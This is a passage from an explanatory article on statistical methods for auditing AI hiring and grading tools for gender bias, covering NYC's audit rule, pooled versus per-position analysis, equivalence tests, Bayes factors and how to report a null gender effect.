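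The rule includes a worked example in which a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". Auditors of scoring tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women do, for an impact ratio of 0.82. That is above four-fifths, and the difference is not significant (p ≈ .21). But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which the rule does not require, runs from about 0.60 to 1.12, so the data do not rule out that women score above the median at only 60% of the men's rate.

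Comparing groups at the median can also hide a gap at the employer's cutoff score. In the earlier table of pass rates, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations gave a ratio of women's to men's pass rates of 0.84 when half of the men passed, but 0.69 when a tenth did.

The rule allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data of its own for a "statistically significant bias audit". The department has not set a requirement for what counts as one. The phrase is confusing because significance is a property of a result, and an unbiased tool should usually give nonsignificant results no matter how much data the auditor has.

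The law's audits measure gender effects, not bias in the sense of unequal scores for equal merit. While the city was drafting the rule, one commenter objected that the proposed audit treats any difference between groups as bias and leaves out whether the scores are valid measures of anything (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). The criticism applies equally to a ratio of 1.00, which could come from a tool that scores both groups at random.

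The law is still in force, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

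The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law firm WilmerHale's November client note, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities.

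Better enforcement would not fix the content of the audits. The department lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The pooled data can come from employers that used the tool to fill different types of positions.

### What pooled audits missed at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues studied what pooling can hide, using data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games, and the model then recommends or does not recommend each applicant. The researchers obtained 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from late 2018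 to the end of 2022. They controlled the research, although pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's applications and found no group whose selection rate would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people, so every group's rate was more than 80% of the highest group's rate.

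Testing each position separately, however, showed adverse impact against Black applicants in about 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed the first screening.

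Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling the data would cancel out the two patterns, as with the opposite gender gaps for the mechanic and nurse jobs.

Pooling positions can also create a gender gap that doesn't exist in any single position. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 80% for both genders and another has a rate of 20%. If 80 of 100 women apply for the more selective job and 80 of 100 men apply for the less selective one, the pooled selection rates are 32% for women and 68% for men. That is a ratio of 0.47, although each job has the same selection rate for women and men.

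Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that this may contradict New York City's guidance. But testing each position separately means running more tests with fewer applicants in each. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which reduced the number of positions found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. They say that the uncorrected results may matter as much for enforcement. With 30 applicants split evenly between two groups, only a gap of about 36 percentage points or more would be significant, even without a correction. Many small positions could therefore have a substantial gap that is not statistically significant.

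The main finding concerns race, but an appendix reports the same analysis for gender. The pooled recommendation rates were 55.1% for women and 55.7% for men, a ratio of 0.99. Seventeen positions (1.75% of those tested) had adverse impact against women, and one had it against men. Those 17 positions received 4,825 applications from women, 0.56% of all women's applications. The AI would have recommended 1,218 more women for them if it had recommended men and women at the same rate.

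Testing by position found far less for gender than for race, but 17 of the 18 positions it flagged point in the same direction. If all 18 were independent chance results, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about once in 7,000 times. Some positions share a model, so they are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain all 17.

A test of gender alone also misses differences within racial groups. Of the applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Bommasani and colleagues interpret these results as racial disparities that affect both genders. This analysis compares each group with the most recommended combination of race and gender, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for women as a whole.

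These data are large enough to support a claim that pymetrics' models recommended men and women at nearly the same overall rate, at least among the roughly half of applicants whose records include a gender. The company was partly aiming for this result, since it tries to remove adverse impact from every model before use. An earlier study it funded found that the seven models examined had been constrained in this way during training. A vendor that adjusts its models until men and women pass at similar rates will get a null gender effect whether or not the scores are accurate for individuals.

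Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance at work. A finding of no bias needs such a measure, though they point out that a finding of adverse impact does not.

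## Methods that can support a claim of no meaningful bias

An equivalence test can support the claim that any gender gap is too small to matter. It requires researchers to state the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin (Δ), which most AI evaluation studies never do. The null hypothesis changes from "the gap is zero" to "the gap is at least as large as the margin". Researchers who want to report fairness then have to show that the gap is smaller than the margin, and a study with too few people fails to do so.

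### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction in which a gap could be too large. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) traces it to drug regulation, where Schuirmann introduced it in 1987 to show that two medicines are equivalent.

Suppose the school from the earlier example keeps its margin of 0.3 standard deviations and finds a gap of 0.1 in favour of women, with 175 essays per group. The standard error is 0.107. The first test is of the hypothesis that the true gap is +0.3 or more. The observed gap is 1.87 standard errors below +0.3, so p = .031. The second test is of the hypothesis that the true gap is −0.3 or less. The observed gap is 3.74 standard errors above −0.3, so p = .0001. Both p-values are below .05, so the school can conclude that the gap is smaller than its margin. It reports the larger p-value,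 .031. It doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must be significant to support that conclusion.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. Each test allows a 5% error on one side, so the matching interval leaves out 5% at each end. As Patra and Jha explain, this is the 90% interval, not the usual 95% one. If the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, both tests are significant. Here it runs from −0.08 to +0.28.

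The textbook chapter *Equivalence testing* describes five ways the results of an ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same data can combine. The table shows these combinations for essay graders with an equivalence margin of ±0.3.

| Essays per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | −0.07 to +0.87 | Nonsignificant | Undecided | No answer |
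| 175 | 0.1 | −0.08 to +0.28 | Nonsignificant | Passes | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | +0.05 to +0.15 | Significant | Passes | A real gap, smaller than the margin |
| 175 | 0.4 | +0.22 to +0.58 | Significant | Undecided | A real gap that may or may not matter |
| 175 | 0.6 | +0.42 to +0.78 | Significant | Fails | A real gap, larger than the margin |

The top row shows the original 50-essay study, which was too small to pass the test. With 25 essays per group, the interval extends about 0.47 on either side of the observed gap, so even a gap of exactly zero would have left the test inconclusive.

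If the true gap is zero, the sample needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 17.1 / Δ²

per group, which is 190 essays for a margin of 0.3 and 1,710 for a margin of 0.1. If the true gap is half the margin, the study needs almost three times as many.

The school would do better to set its margin in points than in standard deviations. A margin of "0.3 standard deviations" changes with the data, because the researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same essays. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that researchers cannot simply plug in the observed standard deviation and proceed as normal. The error from doing so is small with hundreds of essays and larger with a few dozen.

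### Campbell and Lakens's test for analysis of variance

Many AI evaluation studies publish only an F statistic and its degrees of freedom. Campbell and Lakens devised an equivalence test that needs nothing more. It sets a margin for the share of variation that the groups account for, and its hypotheses are

H0: η² ≥ Δ
H1: η² < Δ

where η² is the true share in the population. For J groups and N people, the p-value is the probability of an F as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true share were exactly Δ:

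p = P(F′ ≤ F), where F′ has a noncentral F distribution with J − 1 and N − J degrees of freedom and λ = N × Δ / (1 − Δ)

Small values of F therefore count as evidence against an effect of size Δ.

Their worked example concerns the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour because someone is studying it. Students at four New Zealand universities reported their drinking after hearing that the survey was about either lifestyle or alcohol. Data from 4,580 students in three groups gave F = 0.49. With a margin of .01, the equivalence p-value is about one in a billion, so the data rule out an effect that explains 1% or more of the variation.

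Campbell and Lakens checked the method on 50,000 simulated data sets for each of 32 set-ups, with between 60 and 1,000 people. When the true share equalled the margin, the test wrongly declared the effect negligible the intended 5% of the time at every sample size. It had a good chance of declaring the effect negligible only when the true share was well below the margin.

The test assumes that each person appears in only one group, so it does not suit studies where everyone rates both a male and a female assistant. It also assumes that the groups have equal variance. Campbell and Lakens recommend a version based on Welch's F, which drops that assumption.

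### The AI manager study with a margin of .01

Han and colleagues did not run an equivalence test on their text experiment, in which a pronoun signalled the AI manager's gender, but their tables contain enough to do so. Their analysis has several factors, so the calculation uses the general formula from Caldwell (2025), in *Equivalence Testing for F-tests*, a guide to a statistics package:

λ = Δ / (1 − Δ) × (df1 + df2 + 1)

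With three groups of equal size, a margin of .01 allows a gap of at most 0.25 standard deviations between female and male managers. All the equivalence p-values below are new calculations that Han and colleagues did not publish.

For fairness ratings among players who did not win the award, F(2, 771) = 0.067 and λ = .0101 × 774 = 7.82. If gender explained 1% of the variation, an F this small or smaller would occur only 0.15% of the time (p = .0015), so the test passes. Among players who won, F(2, 372) = 2.257 and λ = 3.79. An F this small or smaller would occur almost half the time if gender explained 1% of the variation (p = .47), so the test does not pass.

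| Outcome | Lost: F | Lost: equivalence p | Won: F | Won: equivalence p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.067 | .0015 | 2.257 | .47 |
| Competence | 0.364 | .011 | 1.965 | .41 |
| Leadership | 0.673 | .027 | 0.866 | .17 |
| Trust | 0.461 | .016 | 1.118 | .22 |
| Teammate | 0.920 | .044 | 0.212 | .035 |
| Willingness | 0.440 | .015 | 1.224 | .25 |

All 12 ordinary tests were nonsignificant, and Han and colleagues describe them all the same way. But among losing players, the data support a claim that gender had little effect on any of the six ratings. Among winners, the data support that claim for one rating and are inconclusive for the other five.

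The F of 0.067 is smaller than chance alone usually produces, so p = .0015 somewhat overstates the evidence. Estimating the gap directly is more cautious. If the three groups were equal in size, an F that small means the ratings of female and male managers differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and the 90% interval reaches about 0.18 at most, which is still inside the margin.

If gender had no effect at all, the data from the 378 winners would pass the test only about 26% of the time, compared with 63% for the 777 losers and about 85% for the whole text experiment. With the full sample, an outcome passes if its ordinary p-value is above about .15. The published result, "all *p*s > .10", does not show whether all six outcomes pass.

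### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. BF10 is the probability of the data if there is some effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Values below 1 favour the hypothesis of no effect. Many researchers use the labels in *When numbers fail*, an article on how researchers test published claims, where a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and 10 to 30 is strong.

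Shanks and colleagues used Bayes factors to test an earlier finding by Handley and others that men rate research on gender bias less favourably than women do. They ran three experiments in which members of the public rated a summary of a study that had found bias against female science students. In the first, with 250 people, men gave it an average of 4.31 out of 6 and women 4.49. The p-value was .071 and BF10 was 0.38. This means the data were 2.6 times as likely if there was no gender difference as if there was one, which counts as anecdotal evidence for no difference. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of no difference at 72%.

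The first and third experiments each gave a Bayes factor of 0.38 for an effect over no effect. The second, with 633 people, gave 0.10. All three together gave 0.11, which raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 90%, if both possibilities were equally likely at the start.

An equivalence test supports the same conclusion. Shanks and colleagues planned the second experiment around an effect of d = 0.2, which gives a margin of ±0.2 standard deviations. The 90% confidence interval for the pooled gap, calculated from their published t values, runs from about −0.04 to +0.16 and so falls inside that margin. The first and third experiments do not pass the test on their own.

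But a Bayes factor depends on the prior, the distribution of effect sizes that researchers would expect if there were an effect. The usual default is a bell-shaped Cauchy distribution with a width of 0.707, which puts half of its probability on effects larger than 0.707 standard deviations in either direction. Few gender gaps in ratings are close to that large. A small real gap therefore fits this prior badly, and the Bayes factor tends to favour no effect.

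The next table shows Bayes factors recalculated from the published t values, using a normal approximation. A one-sided alternative hypothesis allows only gaps in the direction that Handley and others reported.

| Alternative hypothesis | BF10, first experiment | BF10, all three |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, width 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Two-sided, width 0.707 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Two-sided, width 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
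| One-sided, width 0.707 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| One-sided, width 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.59 |

The published figures match the second row, although Shanks and colleagues present them beside a one-sided prediction. Under a prediction of small effects in the expected direction, the first experiment slightly favours a gender difference.

Shanks and colleagues conclude from 11 experiments, including earlier ones by two other teams, that "it would be hard to deny that there is a true effect", though a small one. This is consistent with a Bayes factor of 0.11, which only shows that an effect of zero predicted their own data better than a spread of mostly large effects did. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting Bayes factors for several widths of that spread, as *Fear in the Theater of the Mind*, a study of conditioned fear, does with 0.707, 1 and 1.41. For small gaps, adding narrower widths would be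 more useful than wider ones.

Bayes factors and equivalence tests seldom contradict each other. In simulations by Campbell and Lakens, one method found an effect and the other found none in fewer than 6% of data sets. But the methods often differed over whether the data were conclusive, and they agreed only 49% of the time with an equivalence margin of .01 and a Bayes factor threshold of 3. Neither method makes up for a small sample. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied both to replications of published null findings, and 11 studies remained inconclusive.

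### Who sets the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so a researcher can pass any system by choosing a wide enough one. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that stakeholders generally do not agree on the smallest effect that matters. An employer, a rejected applicant and a regulator would probably each give a different answer.

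A small change in the margin can change the result. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether safeguards such as a right to appeal matter more to job seekers when the hiring tool makes more errors. Four of the five safeguards passed at the preregistered margin of ±0.05, meaning that their value barely changed with the error rate. Only two passed at ±0.03, and the bias audit was one of the two that no longer did.

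Recent AI studies have chosen their margins in different ways. Vohra and Ravikiran audited five language models with name swaps and set their margins at the racial disparities published in an earlier study, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. The disparities in hiring ratings were significantly smaller than the margin (p = .029), as were those in hiring rankings after the extra data collection (p = .013). This shows that the earlier disparities did not recur at their original size, but a disparity just under 0.090 points could still be harmful. Caldwell also warns that published effects tend to be too large, which makes margins based on them too wide.

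*Relative Bias* (2025) proposes comparing one language model with a set of others, using a multiple of the standard deviation among those others as the margin. This method can detect an outlier, but it cannot support a claim of no bias, because a model can pass by sharing a bias that all the others have, and the margin grows when the comparison models disagree more.

Other researchers report the smallest margin their data would pass instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, calls these figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as evidence of equivalence. This is right because any data set will pass if the margin is wide enough. For example, fairness ratings among the winners in the AI manager study would pass with a margin of about .033. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops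 tests that allow for a margin chosen after seeing the data, but a valid error rate does not make a gap of that size acceptable.

Regulators' existing thresholds are a better starting point, because the party under audit did not choose them. Huang and Hooker's protocol for insurance pricing uses two of them, the 5% price gap from a draft Colorado rule and the four-fifths ratio. A firm passes if its interval lies inside the margin and fails if the interval lies wholly outside. Any other result is classed as "insufficient information", and more data are needed. All 34 Illinois car insurers in their illustration failed, because drivers in mostly minority areas paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in comparable white areas.

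Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a protocol that makes the firm prove compliance. They offer one test that limits false accusations and another that limits missed violations. The first is appropriate before imposing a penalty, but a firm that it does not flag has not shown that its system is fair, just as a nonsignificant gender effect does not show that an AI evaluation is free of bias.

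For hiring tools, the margin can come from pass rates, by reversing the earlier calculation that turned a score gap into a ratio between women's and men's pass rates. If 10% of men pass and the lowest acceptable ratio is four-fifths, the margin is 0.12 standard deviations, the score gap at which 8% of women pass.

| Men who pass | Margin for a ratio of 0.80 | People per gender | Margin for a ratio of 0.90 | People per gender |
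|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 270 | 0.13 | 1,080 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 1,120 | 0.06 | 4,890 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 2,510 | 0.04 | 11,100 |

The sample sizes give an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. A name-swap design needs about 110 résumés instead of the 1,120 in the middle row if the two scores for each résumé correlate at .9. The margin depends on the cut-off, so a vendor cannot choose one margin for every client.

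The four-fifths ratio is also a lenient standard. In the name-swap study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini has a ratio of about 0.97, so it would pass easily even though it clearly favors women. New York City's worked example has a ratio of 0.82 but would not pass, because its interval extends well below 0.80.

### Tolerating a difference that the law forbids

A law against treating someone worse because of gender sets no margin within which such treatment is allowed. If a tool rejects a woman whom it would have accepted under a man's name, it has treated her worse because of gender, however small the average gap is. Small gaps also add up. Gemma-4-31B's gap of 0.18 percentage points would give women 1,800 more callbacks than men if a million of each submitted identical applications.

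The objection is sound against anyone who treats a margin as permission for gaps within it. It is weaker against the test itself, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. Without a margin, the claim of no bias either goes untested or rests on a nonsignificant result, which could miss a gap of unknown size. With a margin, readers at least know how large a gap the study could have missed.

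Researchers can take the objection into account when they report results. Describing a gap as "no bias" is inaccurate if the gap is statistically significant but inside the margin, as in the third row of the essay table. Where the law concerns individuals, the average gap is less relevant than the share of decisions that change when only the gender changes, compared with a suitable baseline.

### Passing through many model runs

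A language model can score the same résumés thousands of times at little cost, and more runs narrow the confidence interval for the gender gap. If the true gap is larger than the equivalence margin, the extra data make passing an equivalence test less likely, so computing power alone is not enough to pass.

The main danger is pseudoreplication, which here means treating score pairs from the same résumé as independent. In the earlier example of 10 résumés and 2,000 pairs, the average gap would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points under that assumption, but not if the analysis treated the 10 résumés as the sample.

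In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models' internal activity, the researchers fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance. One result fell inside the margin when they analysed individual measurements. When they grouped the measurements by prompt, it was still nonsignificant but no longer inside the margin, so they kept only the weaker conclusion.

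Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests but used only 12 basic applications for each of hiring, lending and medical triage. They say their conclusions about applications in general rest on few profiles.

Systems that always give the same output for the same input need different standard errors too. When a regression is fitted to their scores, the leftover variation comes from the regression's poor fit rather than random noise. Huang and Hooker found that allowing for this changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. Evaluators who use the usual formula can therefore wrongly conclude that a system has no meaningful bias, or fail to reach a conclusion about a fair one.

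### What a passed test covers

Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests". The models they tested gave the first candidate in a list an advantage of 0.11 ranking positions, more than the 0.067 they had set as the margin for race. A small gap under one arrangement therefore does not guarantee a small gap under another. Similarly, passing a test on men and women overall does not show that the result holds for Black women and white women separately.

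An equivalence test can also pass because the score barely responds to anything. Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, had two image models rate 743 works from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art by how closely each matched phrases such as "an important masterpiece of fine art". For one model, the test showed that the gap between male and female artists was smaller than d = 0.25 (p = .021), but could not show that it was smaller than 0.20 (p = .071). The artist's gender, the medium, the century and the picture's shape together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Singh and colleagues conclude that the score is a coarse, insensitive measure and that their result does not prove the models fair. One way to check for this problem is to plant a bias of known size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

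Small gaps can also compound across stages. If applicants must pass three AI screens in turn, and women pass each at 92% of men's rate, the final ratio is 0.92³, or about 0.78. The whole process would then fail the four-fifths rule even though each stage meets it.

### Wording for a null gender effect

A good report gives the gap in its original units, its interval, the margin and the reason for it, and how the study held merit equal. For the grader with 175 essays per group, a suitable wording is:

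> "Women's essays scored 0.15 points higher than men's on the ten-point scale (95% CI −0.17 to +0.47; F(1, 348) = 0.87, p = .35). Before collecting data, we set a margin of 0.45 points, because a larger gap would change [number] in 100 final grades. The gap was smaller than this margin (two one-sided tests, p = .031; 90% CI −0.11 to +0.41). We matched the women's and men's essays on marks from teachers who did not know the writers' gender. The result applies to this version of the grader, this prompt and science essays. It does not rule out smaller gaps, or larger ones on other topics or within subgroups."

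For the original 50 essays, with the same matching and the same margin, the wording is:

> "Women's essays scored 0.6 points higher than men's (95% CI −0.25 to +1.45; F(1, 48) = 2.00, p = .16). The 90% interval, −0.11 to +1.31, extends beyond our margin of 0.45 points. The study therefore does not show whether the grader has a gender bias large enough to matter."

The abstract needs the same care because many people read only that. The larger study's abstract can include the statement "any gender gap in science essays was smaller than 0.45 points", and the smaller study's can include "the data were too few to tell whether the grader is biased".
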